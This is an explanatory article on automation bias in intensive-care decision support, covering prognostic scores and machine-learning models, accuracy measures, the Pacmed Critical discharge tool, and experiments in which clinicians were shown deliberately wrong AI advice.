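# Automation bias in clinical decision support, and measuring clinicians' own accuracy before AI is introduced in intensive care

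## Prognosis in intensive care and the tools that predict it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician predictions, alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. In intensive care, much of this software is prognostic, meaning that it estimates the probability of a future outcome such as death, organ failure or a return to the unit after discharge. Doctors and nurses forecast the same outcomes every day, mostly without writing down a number. When software shows them an estimate, some follow it instead of doing their own checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Whether this helps or harms patients depends on how accurate the software is and how accurate the clinicians were before it was installed. A hospital can only learn how accurate its clinicians were by measuring it.

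An intensive care unit (ICU) treats people whose organs are failing or may soon fail. The World Federation of Societies of Intensive and Critical Care Medicine defines it as an organised system that combines specialised medical and nursing care, enhanced monitoring and several means of supporting organs (cited in *Integrating Structured and Unstructured EHR Data for Predicting Mortality by Machine Learning*). A ventilator takes over breathing, vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels) keep blood pressure up, and a dialysis machine does the work of the kidneys. *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure* (Piasecki, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a worldwide ICU mortality of about 16%. Among the 4,816 Amsterdam patients in that study, who all needed both a ventilator and drugs to support the circulation, about 26% died in the ICU.

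### Decisions that rest on a forecast

Escalation is the most immediate of these decisions. A doctor who puts a tired patient on a ventilator expects the patient to get worse without it and to have some chance of coming off it. If the patient has no such chance, the treatment prolongs dying.

Clinicians rely on the same kind of judgement when they talk with families, who want to know whether the patient will live and in what condition. They also rely on it when deciding whether to limit treatment, for example by not starting dialysis, or to withdraw life support. If a team withdraws the ventilator because it expects a patient to die, the patient usually does die, and nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

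Discharge decisions are less dramatic but far more frequent. A patient moved to an ordinary ward too early may deteriorate where fewer nurses are watching, while one who stays too long risks a hospital-acquired infection and occupies a bed that someone else may need. *The epidemiology of ICU readmissions across ten health systems* covers 185,241 adult admissions. Of the patients who left the ICU, 8.6% came back during the same hospital stay, 1.9% of them within a day. In-hospital mortality was 20.6% among those who returned and 2.1% among those who did not. This gap explains why doctors worry about early discharge, but it does not show that early discharge causes deaths, because sicker patients are more likely both to return and to die.

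Bed availability also affects discharge decisions. *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools* surveyed 64 ICU physicians in the Netherlands, of whom 95% agreed that readmission was an important factor in deciding on discharge and 73% named bed availability. They disagreed about whether the decision was complex, with 36% thinking it was and 34% thinking it was not.

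### The clinician and the model

A clinician's forecast draws on things that no database holds, such as how a patient looks, how hard they are working to breathe, and what the family has told the nurse about life before the admission. Lincen Yang, who worked on a new discharge model in Leiden, acknowledges in ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026) that an algorithm can find patterns across ten years of records, more than any doctor could remember, but does not see the individual patient. Clinicians' decisions also vary, and *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* attributes part of the delay in moving patients out of American units to this variation.

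Severity scores are the older kind of model. Researchers use records of thousands of past admissions to find which measurements were associated with death, and give each one a weight. For a new patient, a clinician or a computer combines the weighted values into a score or an estimated risk of death. Three well-known examples are APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), SAPS (Simplified Acute Physiology Score) and MPM (Mortality Probability Model), all based on the severity of illness around admission. Hospitals use them to identify high-risk patients and to compare mortality between units. SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, grades six organ systems from 0 to 4. Its designers meant it to describe how badly the organs are failing at a given moment, though higher totals are also associated with higher mortality.

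A score from the first day soon becomes outdated, but it can be recalculated. Wolters Kluwer reported in 2020 that Omar Badawi and colleagues at Philips Healthcare had tested three risk scores as running markers of severity and found that they performed reasonably well throughout the stay, including in uses they were not designed for. A score that needs a full day of data also comes too late for patients who leave the unit sooner. *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission* describes one set of models that runs at admission and another that runs at 24 hours. In the test data for the admission models, 38.4% of patients had left the unit, alive or dead, within a day.

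Machine-learning models use more variables than the scores, learn how those variables interact, and can produce a new estimate whenever new data arrive. ICT&health's *Slimme modellen moeten alarmdruk op de IC helpen verminderen* describes models that Roy van Mierlo built for his doctorate in Eindhoven. They use continuous heart and blood-pressure signals to predict whether a patient will deteriorate within the next hour, but they are not yet in daily use. *Integration, challenges, and future of artificial intelligence in critical care medicine* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning models predict death better than APACHE and SOFA do, but that few have reached routine practice. It is a narrative review and did not formally check the studies it covers for bias.

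What goes into a model is mostly what the hospital records anyway. The one that Piasecki and colleagues built uses data from the first 24 hours:

- age, sex, the reason for admission and the admitting specialty
- heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation and urine output
- ventilator settings
- scales for consciousness and sedation
- blood tests, among them lactate, creatinine, bilirubin and platelets
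- treatments, including the dose of noradrenaline (a vasopressor), antibiotics and transfusions

The lowest consciousness score, age and the lowest platelet count had the most influence on its predictions. A high dose of noradrenaline or a switch to a stronger antibiotic records a doctor's decision, so the model partly picks up the treating team's own assessment of how ill the patient is. This is one reason models perform worse outside the setting where they were developed. Van Mierlo found that a model from the United States did not simply transfer to Dutch practice. Differences in how often hospitals order certain blood tests are enough to change the data behind a prediction.

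### What it means for a forecast to be accurate

The share of forecasts that come true is a nearly useless measure when the outcome is rare. If 6 in 100 patients return to the ICU or die after discharge, someone who predicts a good outcome for every patient is right 94% of the time but misses all 6 who do badly.

Sensitivity and specificity avoid this by measuring patients with and without the outcome separately. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the forecaster flagged. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the forecaster left unflagged. Both depend on the risk threshold for flagging a patient. Piasecki and colleagues flagged every patient whose predicted risk of death was above 50%, which gave a sensitivity of 0.49 and a specificity of 0.93. In a group of 1,000 patients of whom 256 die, the model would flag about 126 of those who die, miss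 130, and flag about 49 of the 744 survivors. A lower threshold would catch more of the deaths but raise more false alarms.

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher risks to the patients who turn out to have the outcome than to those who do not, and it does not depend on any one threshold. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model that missed half of the deaths at the 50% threshold has a respectable AUROC of 0.83, so a doctor who hears only the AUROC could easily expect too much of a flag at that threshold.

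Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. When predictions are well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a risk of 20% have the outcome.

A forecaster can be good at ranking patients by risk but poor at estimating how large the risk is, or the reverse. For example, an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) who assesses 100 patients on the day they might leave could rank them well but always estimate double the actual risk.

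| Patients | Risk the intensivist gives | Patients who return or die | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 1 | 2% |
| 40 | 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10 | 80% | 4 | 40% |

The AUROC here is 0.79, and it would still be 0.79 if every estimate were halved, because the order of the estimates would not change. But if the unit kept anyone with a risk above 15% for another night, 50 patients would stay based on the intensivist's estimates, although only 10 have a true risk that high. The other 40 would occupy beds because their risks were overestimated, an error that the AUROC does not measure.

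### Pacmed Critical

Pacmed Critical, a Dutch tool for this discharge decision, estimates the probability that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward will return to the ICU or die unexpectedly within seven days. The Amsterdam company Pacmed developed it with Paul Elbers and Patrick Thoral, intensivists at Amsterdam UMC, and the university hospital began using it in August 2022, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam hospital to use AI to guide ICU discharges in world’s first* (2022). The intensivist opens it with a button in the patient data system, as Thoral and Pacmed's co-founder Wouter Kroese explain in ICT&health's *Artificial Intelligence adviseert Amsterdam UMC bij ontslag IC-patiënt*. The screen shows the combined risk, the factors behind it, and how the risk has changed over time.

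The best public evidence on the Amsterdam model's accuracy comes from a second hospital. In *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023) ran the model on records from Leiden, where 577 of 10,052 admissions (5.7%) ended in readmission or death within a week of discharge. The AUROC fell from 0.78 in Amsterdam to 0.72 in Leiden, although the two hospitals are of the same type, in the same country, and treat patients of similar age. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the true drop may be smaller. When the researchers retrained the model on Leiden data, the AUROC rose to 0.79. The retrained versions at first gave risks that were too extreme and, on the whole, too low, but rescaling the probabilities to fit observed frequencies corrected this. All of these figures come from running the model on old records, without doctors using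 its predictions.

The tool spread from Amsterdam to Santeon, a group of seven Dutch teaching hospitals. The Maasstad and OLVG hospitals started using it in 2023, and ICT&health's *Santeon project AI in the ICU enters new phase* (2024) announced an extension to others. The Catharina hospital in Eindhoven became the third in the group to use it, according to *AI helpt het Catharina Ziekenhuis IC-bedden beter te benutten* on the healthcare news site Skipr. In that article, a Catharina intensivist stressed that the doctor always makes the decision.

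Several Dutch ICUs have adopted Pacmed Critical, but it is unclear whether all of them still use it in 2026. In the slides *Lessons of 12 years of AI in Dutch Health Care* (Kroese, 2026), Pacmed's co-founder describes a shift of focus from medical decision support to patient throughput and capacity. OLVG's earlier work with Pacmed was mainly decision support on the ICU, but its new agreement centres on forecasting occupancy and staffing, according to Skipr's *OLVG sluit nieuwe deal met AI-onderneming voor intensievere samenwerking*. The Gelre hospitals are also starting with the capacity forecast, ICT&health's *Gelre komt met AI-oplossingen voor HiX op IC* reports. Kroese's slides do not list the hospitals where intensivists still consult the discharge prediction.

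Kroese, who sells the software, also describes a patient with pancreatitis whom Amsterdam UMC kept in the ICU for one more night because of it, and who needed a breathing tube that night. A fair assessment would also count the patients who were kept in the ICU unnecessarily because of the software and those it wrongly classified as safe to leave.

Investigators at Amsterdam UMC designed a pilot study that could supply part of such a count. Veeva's *Evaluation of clinical implementation of machine learning based decision support*, a copy of the study's public registration, describes the procedure. After the morning handover, the treatment team picks the patients who seem ready for the ward. For each one, the attending intensivist estimates the risk of readmission or death within seven days, from 0 to 100%, and records the main reasons and a confidence of low, medium or high. During the months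 when the tool is available, the team then looks at its prediction and the intensivist answers the same questions again. The main outcomes, which Syfrah lists from the same registration, are the AUROC and calibration of the model compared with those of the intensivists. The investigators planned to include 1,500 patients and do not appear to have published results.

The pilot treats the intensivist as a forecaster with their own track record. Suppose an intensivist working alone judges 80 of 100 discharges correctly, the tool judges 85 correctly, and the two never err on the same patient. If the intensivist always follows the tool, the total rises to 85, but all 15 remaining errors fall on patients the intensivist would have judged correctly alone. If the intensivist chooses correctly every time the two disagree, the total rises to 100. An intensivist who always chose wrongly would get only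 65 right, 15 fewer than when working alone. The tool's accuracy therefore isn't enough to predict how accurate a clinician with some skill will be after seeing a prediction that is usually, but not always, right.

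## How automated advice changes a clinician's judgement

Suppose an intensivist is deciding whether a man recovering from pneumonia can leave the ICU. After the morning round, she thinks he is probably ready, although he is still breathing a little fast. She then opens the discharge tool, which estimates his risk of readmission or death within a week at 3%. Before deciding, she can recheck the chart and the patient to see whether that estimate is believable, or she can rely on the estimate alone.

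*Nothing works without the doctor* reports interviews with physicians who had just tried out a decision support system. Some had taken its recommendation as the starting point for their own judgement, while many others preferred to finish their own assessment first and then use the recommendation to question it. The order matters because a doctor who starts from the recommendation has no view of their own to compare it with, and so cannot notice a disagreement.

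Doctors can catch wrong advice by checking it. In 2019, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi reported that participants in a prescribing experiment spent less time viewing the information they needed for a check when they had decision support. When the support was wrong, participants who checked less made more prescribing errors.

Researchers divide the errors caused by automated advice into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the tool gives a healthy patient a risk of 40% and the doctor therefore keeps him in the unit. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a deterioration alarm stays silent and nobody looks into a patient's fast breathing. An error based on a risk estimate can fit both definitions. A falsely low risk of 3% is both a wrong recommendation to transfer the patient and a missing warning,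 so two researchers could reasonably classify the same transfer differently.

### Origins in aviation

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s from research on pilots in automated cockpits. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes their definition, which describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. On this definition, the fault lies in the search for information, before the final choice. A pilot who reads every instrument carefully and still agrees with a false alert has made a mistake, but it isn't automation bias by this definition.

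Early experiments differed in which error was more common. Goddard's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, cites two studies by Skitka's group that found more commission than omission errors, and one by Mosier's group that found an omission rate of 55% and no commission errors. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. This is a concern for intensive care, where several people often discuss a patient in front of the same screen.

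Much of the early medical research concerned software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays and machines that print a diagnosis on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. In both cases the doctor can see the raw data and could, in principle, ignore the machine's reading. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians still accepted a quarter of the ECG machine's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

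### Complacency and anchoring

Automation complacency is a failure to monitor a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are busy with other things and their shift is nearly over. This describes a nurse who prepares an infusion and trusts the monitor to sound an alarm, but not the intensivist with the discharge tool, who is looking at the prediction when she accepts it.

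Automation bias and automation complacency are hard to separate in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both through the way people allocate attention. Romeo and Conti (2025) use the terms interchangeably in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, though they acknowledge that other researchers separate them. Goddard dealt with this by pooling only experiments on commission errors, since an omission error could easily be a lapse of attention.

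Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that a number people have just seen pulls their own estimates towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. This effect, called anchoring, need not involve a machine. A doctor can check everything and still make an estimate that is too close to the number they saw.

For numerical estimates, researchers measure this pull with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

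The weight a clinician gives to advice can be measured by how far she moves from her first estimate towards the tool's. If an intensivist starts at 10%, sees a prediction of 30% and settles on 20%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the tool, and 1 that she adopted its number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this measure with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction for each image. Their average weight was 0.51. The paper compares this with about 0.3 in earlier research on advice-taking and 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI tool.

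Moving halfway towards advice can be reasonable, because when two forecasters are equally accurate and err independently, the average of their forecasts is usually more accurate than either one. Advice becomes a problem when clinicians give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. The pathologists gave less weight to the AI's poorer predictions, but these still shifted their estimates.

### Counting changed decisions

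When the answer is simply right or wrong, researchers count how often clinicians switch answers after seeing the advice. A right-to-wrong switch occurs when a clinician answers correctly alone, then changes to a wrong answer. A wrong-to-right switch is the reverse, and the number of these minus the number of right-to-wrong switches gives the net effect on accuracy. Other studies measure agreement with wrong advice, which is the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians' final decisions match. This measure doesn't require a first answer, but it includes clinicians who would have made the same mistake anyway, so it needs a comparison group that saw no advice.

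The size of a switching rate depends heavily on the denominator. The intensivist in the earlier example judges 80 of 100 discharges correctly on her own, and her tool judges 85 correctly and never errs on the same patient as she does. If she switches to the tool's answer in 10 of the 20 cases she had wrong and in 6 of the 15 cases the tool has wrong, she finishes with 84 correct decisions, which is better than she did alone and slightly worse than the tool. Her 6 right-to-wrong switches are 6% of all decisions, 7.5% of the decisions she had right, and 40% of the cases in which the tool was wrong.

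Published rates of switching from a right to a wrong answer are mostly percentages of all cases. In a 1999 study by Friedman that Goddard reviews, doctors gained the correct diagnosis after consulting diagnostic software in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. Because the 6% is a share of all cases, doctors must have abandoned a higher share of their correct first diagnoses. The three other studies that Goddard lists found right-to-wrong switches in 7%, 8% and 11% of cases, but the 11% comes from doctors looking up information themselves rather than getting advice on a patient from software.

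In Westbrook's 2005 study, only 29% of the clinicians' answers were right before they used the system, and 50% were right afterwards. If the 7% that went from right to wrong is a share of all answers, the clinicians abandoned roughly a quarter of the answers they had right at first. The rate of harm therefore looks much smaller when it is calculated from all answers than from the initially correct ones. The system was still very useful to the clinicians, because so many of their first answers were wrong.

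Rosbach and colleagues found a similar rate, with 38 right-to-wrong switches in 560 assessments (7%), but only 29 wrong-to-right switches. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, a cut-off that matters for genetic testing. By that count the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. The pathologists never did a second round without the AI, so some of the switches may be ordinary variation between two readings of the same image.

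The review *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) covered 74 studies and pooled the four healthcare experiments that were similar enough. In these, wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% compared with no decision support (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). This figure is often quoted as a measure of agreement with wrong advice, and Goddard's thesis describes the review in more detail.

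This is a relative increase, and the underlying counts are easier to interpret. Participants made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases with wrong advice (54%) and in 172 of 407 cases without it (42%). The wrong advice therefore added about 12 errors per 100 cases to the 42 that participants would have made anyway. Reporting only the 54% would greatly overstate the software's effect.

The 26% figure also comes from a narrow set of experiments. Three of the four were about ECGs. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten medication orders, which is quite different from following a recommendation. Goddard pooled only the cases in which the advice was wrong, so the 26% cannot show whether a tool does more harm than good overall. Most of the 74 studies found that people performed better with decision support, but the studies rarely reported how accurate the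 support was, so a reader can't work out how often to expect wrong advice.

### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

People tend to avoid the mental effort of checking automated advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* adds that they may hand over responsibility along with the task, which makes them less vigilant than they would be alone. In a 2017 review summarised by Romeo and Conti, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task as well as in people doing several at once, so multitasking could not be the whole explanation. They proposed that verification complexity, meaning how difficult it is to establish that the automation is right, also plays a part. People are more likely to trust the system when they shouldn't if its advice is hard to check.

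If this is correct, prognostic tools are a difficult case. A doctor can look up whether two drugs interact, but no test on the day of discharge will confirm that a patient's risk is 3% rather than 12%. She can only make her own forecast and see whether it is close to the tool's.

The evidence that a heavier workload increases automation bias is mixed. Goddard cites studies in which busier people relied more on automation, but also one in which harder trials improved performance, apparently because people inspected the data more closely. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found both omission and commission errors when alerts in a simulated prescribing system were wrong, but neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed how often people made them. A separate analysis of the same experiment did not find that high mental load caused the errors.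 These results do not rule out verification complexity as a cause, because a complicated prescription may still be easy to check.

The evidence on time pressure is even less consistent. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Pathologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. They relied more on the AI under the countdown, giving its advice an average weight of 0.54 instead of 0.48. Their switched answers were also further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19, but this difference could easily be chance because each group had only 19 widely scattered answers.

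Earlier experiments outside medicine conflict too. Rosbach and colleagues cite one from 2008 in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and one from 2022 in which they relied on it less. Perhaps reading the advice sometimes takes longer than making the decision, so a hurried person would skip the advice rather than accept it unchecked. A countdown also poorly simulates a full ICU, where a doctor who spends longer on one patient has less time for the others.

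The evidence on experience is more consistent, as long as one separates experience of the work from experience of the tool. In Goddard's review, clinicians with more experience of the work were generally better at recognising wrong advice. The pathologists' reliance on the AI also fell with years in the profession, by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale for each step up between four experience bands. But experience protects only partially. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which found large losses of accuracy even among very experienced radiologists. Less experienced users rely on the advice more, but they may also gain the most when it is right.

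Goddard cites a study in which people monitored a system less closely the longer they had used it. An intensivist may therefore become better at prognosis over the years while becoming less inclined to question the software.

Goddard considered trust possibly the strongest driver of over-reliance, which means accepting advice that one should reject. Trust usually grows with a system's reliability, and people who rarely see an error stop looking for one. In some experiments in her review, people performed better with a less reliable system because they stayed alert. A rise in a prognostic tool's accuracy may therefore not bring an equal rise in the accuracy of the doctors who use it.

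People also weigh their trust in the system against their confidence in their own answer. In one study that Goddard reviews, physicians accepted the software's suggestion more readily when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. This can be sensible, provided that doctors tend to be less sure when they are wrong, but a doctor who is confident and wrong will reject help she needs.

Rosbach and colleagues found that confidence in the unaided estimate was only weakly associated with lower reliance on the AI, but confidence in the assisted estimate was associated with higher reliance. They suggest that feeling confident with AI support may increase dependence on it. It is at least as plausible that reliance increases confidence, since a pathologist whose estimate ends up near the AI's feels surer because a second opinion agrees.

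In the most recent review of these causes, Romeo and Conti examined 35 quantitative experimental studies from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in healthcare and other fields. They conclude that the bias is affected by trust and limited attention, and also by people's knowledge of AI, their professional expertise, their cognitive style and how difficult the advice is to verify. They also conclude that explaining the AI's reasoning often fails to reduce the bias. They left out conference papers, where much research on human–computer interaction appears. Because so many possible causes are spread over only 35 studies, the review gives a clearer picture of which causes may matter than of how much each contributes.

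### When outcomes contradict the advice

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn from experience that a tool is wrong, using two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided, one patient at a time, whether to give an experimental drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The classification was false, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. After each decision, the physician immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

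In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 100, for both groups of physicians. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled barely sensitive | Correct rating |
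|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Labelling patients by their sensitivity to the drug changed whom the physicians treated, and it still affected their beliefs about the drug after 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, their average rating of the drug's effect was almost exactly right for the "barely sensitive" patients but too high for the others. In the second, the drug had no effect, but they rated its effect as substantial in both groups.

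Part of the reason is that following the label changed the evidence. At the average treatment rates of the first experiment, a physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. The drug had the same effect in both groups, so these rates produce about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, and the label looked correct to anyone who only counted recoveries. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but the "highly sensitive" group had only about three untreated patients.

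This explanation is incomplete. In the second experiment, the physicians left about 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, and around 13 recovered anyway. That was enough to suggest the drug did nothing, yet the average rating for this group was still 47.

Vinas and colleagues measured trust only once, at the end of the first experiment, when the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude towards AI was related to how often they gave the drug. The results therefore show that contrary outcomes failed to correct the physicians' decisions and beliefs, but not how their trust changed over time.

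It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to AI. No group saw patients without labels, or with labels from a human expert, and the same researchers had earlier found the same pattern in internet volunteers who were not told that the classifications came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some deference was reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had not been told whether anyone had validated the system. A doctor who knows the illness and can examine the patient might do better. But the feedback in these experiments was far clearer than what intensivists get. They learn what happened to a discharged patient days later, if at all, and never learn what would have happened if the patient had stayed.

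### Rejecting correct advice

Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting advice that one should accept. When Goddard wrote her thesis, medical researchers had studied clinicians' disuse of decision support far more than their over-reliance on it. The pathologists adopted the AI's verdict over their own first answer in only 67 of 560 assessments, and Rosbach and colleagues concluded that they were hesitant to do so whether the AI was right or wrong.

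Several things can cause under-reliance. Romeo and Conti note that a system's failures, particularly the first, can sharply reduce trust. They add that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, can lead people to rely too much on a model when its output matches their view and too little when it could correct a mistake. Some of the physicians interviewed in *Nothing works without the doctor* went back to their own assessment when they could no longer follow the reasons for a recommendation. This is sound if the recommendation is wrong, but the reasons for a correct one can be just as hard to follow.

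The same doctor can rely on a tool too much and too little in one week. The intensivist who ended with 84 correct decisions out of 100 made 6 errors by following the tool and 10 by overruling it when it was right, so under-reliance caused more of her errors than over-reliance did. If a warning about automation bias persuaded her to ignore the tool altogether, she would avoid the 6 errors but lose the 10 corrections she had accepted, leaving her with 80 correct decisions.

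## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong advice

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to know which advice was wrong, and on a ward they often learn this late or never. Most therefore use cases with known answers and deliberately make some of the suggestions wrong. Comparing clinicians' answers after wrong and right advice shows how strongly they respond to suggestions. To find out how much wrong advice lowers accuracy, researchers also need to know how accurate clinicians are on such cases without advice.

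### False suggestions on scans

The mammography experiment mentioned earlier did not include such unaided answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from harmless findings to probable cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 suggestions (30%) wrong.

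| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists in the top row graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Every reading came with a suggestion, so their accuracy without one is unknown. If it was 75%, right suggestions raised it by 5 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 55. If it was 40%, right suggestions raised it by 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by 20. The figures fit both possibilities equally well. Each radiologist also saw right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

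If the middle column describes the 28 test mammograms with correct suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% of all 40 correctly. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, so they must have rejected a fair number of the tool's correct suggestions, even though they accepted most of the false ones.

More experienced radiologists were less inclined to follow suggestions that were too high. On the researchers' measure of this bias, the inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. These scores are a better sign of deference than the table, which can't show on its own that experienced radiologists deferred less, because they would probably also have graded more mammograms correctly without help.

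Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, avoided the problem of unequal cases by making two versions of each case, one with a plausible AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a false estimate. The two estimates differed by 33 to 80 percentage points. The cases were 15 fictitious breast-imaging reports, which the researchers wrote with ChatGPT and two radiologists checked. Twenty radiology residents each saw one version of every case, with a false estimate in about half. A percentage risk is also closer than a BI-RADS category to what a prognostic tool displays.

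The ten early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was plausible and 45.3% when it was false. The ten advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively. The largest drop came when early-stage residents saw a falsely reassuring estimate for a malignant case. They chose correctly in 12 of 25 such assessments, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was plausible.

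The residents noticed a problem with the false estimates. Their median confidence was 4 out of 5 for plausible estimates and 2 for false ones, although early-stage residents still gave the false estimates a 3. But this experiment also had no unaided readings, and the correct answer for each case was the consensus of the two radiologists who had prepared it.

In a small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans the AI had marked harmless anatomy as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

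The three groups read these scans almost equally well without the AI, so the difference between them when they used it seems to reflect how readily they deferred to the AI, rather than their skill at reading scans. Thirty readings per group is a very small sample, though, and in the mammography experiment even the very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

Those false markings could cause commission errors, whereas an AI that misses a cancer can cause omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors. The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer. They also fixed their eyes on the cancers less often and for a shorter time. This fits Mosier and Skitka's idea that automation bias begins while people are searching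 for information, before they make a decision.

### Respiratory failure with a measured baseline

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), recorded clinicians' unaided accuracy before showing them any predictions. It was a vignette study, in which clinicians judge written or recorded cases instead of patients in their care. It had 457 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states who look after hospital inpatients.

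Each clinician read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged separately for each patient whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was present. The first two vignettes came without AI predictions, the next six came with predictions from either a standard model or a systematically biased one, and the ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations alongside the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

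Jabbour and colleagues found that the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments when unaided. According to MDedge, predictions from the standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. Predictions from the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and Jabbour and colleagues found that the explanations did not reduce the harm.

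The loss is much smaller than the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists, partly because the mammography gap also includes the benefit of right advice. Jabbour and colleagues could separate that benefit from the harm of biased advice. In their experiment, the gap between sound and biased advice without explanations was about 14 points, of which 3 were benefit and 11 were harm. The tasks also differ in that a clinician judging pneumonia has the patient's whole history and answers yes or no, while a radiologist must choose one of several categories from the images.

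The loss was four times as large as the gain, so clinicians would do worse on average than they did alone if more than about one in five predictions came from the biased model. This matters for any hospital that cannot tell which kind of model it has.

The baseline has two weaknesses. Each clinician assessed only two vignettes without AI, although with three assessments per vignette this gave about 2,700 judgements in total. Everyone also did the unaided vignettes first, so the apparent effect of the AI includes any effect of practice or fatigue. Neither weakness seems likely to produce an 11-point fall with one model and a small rise with the other.

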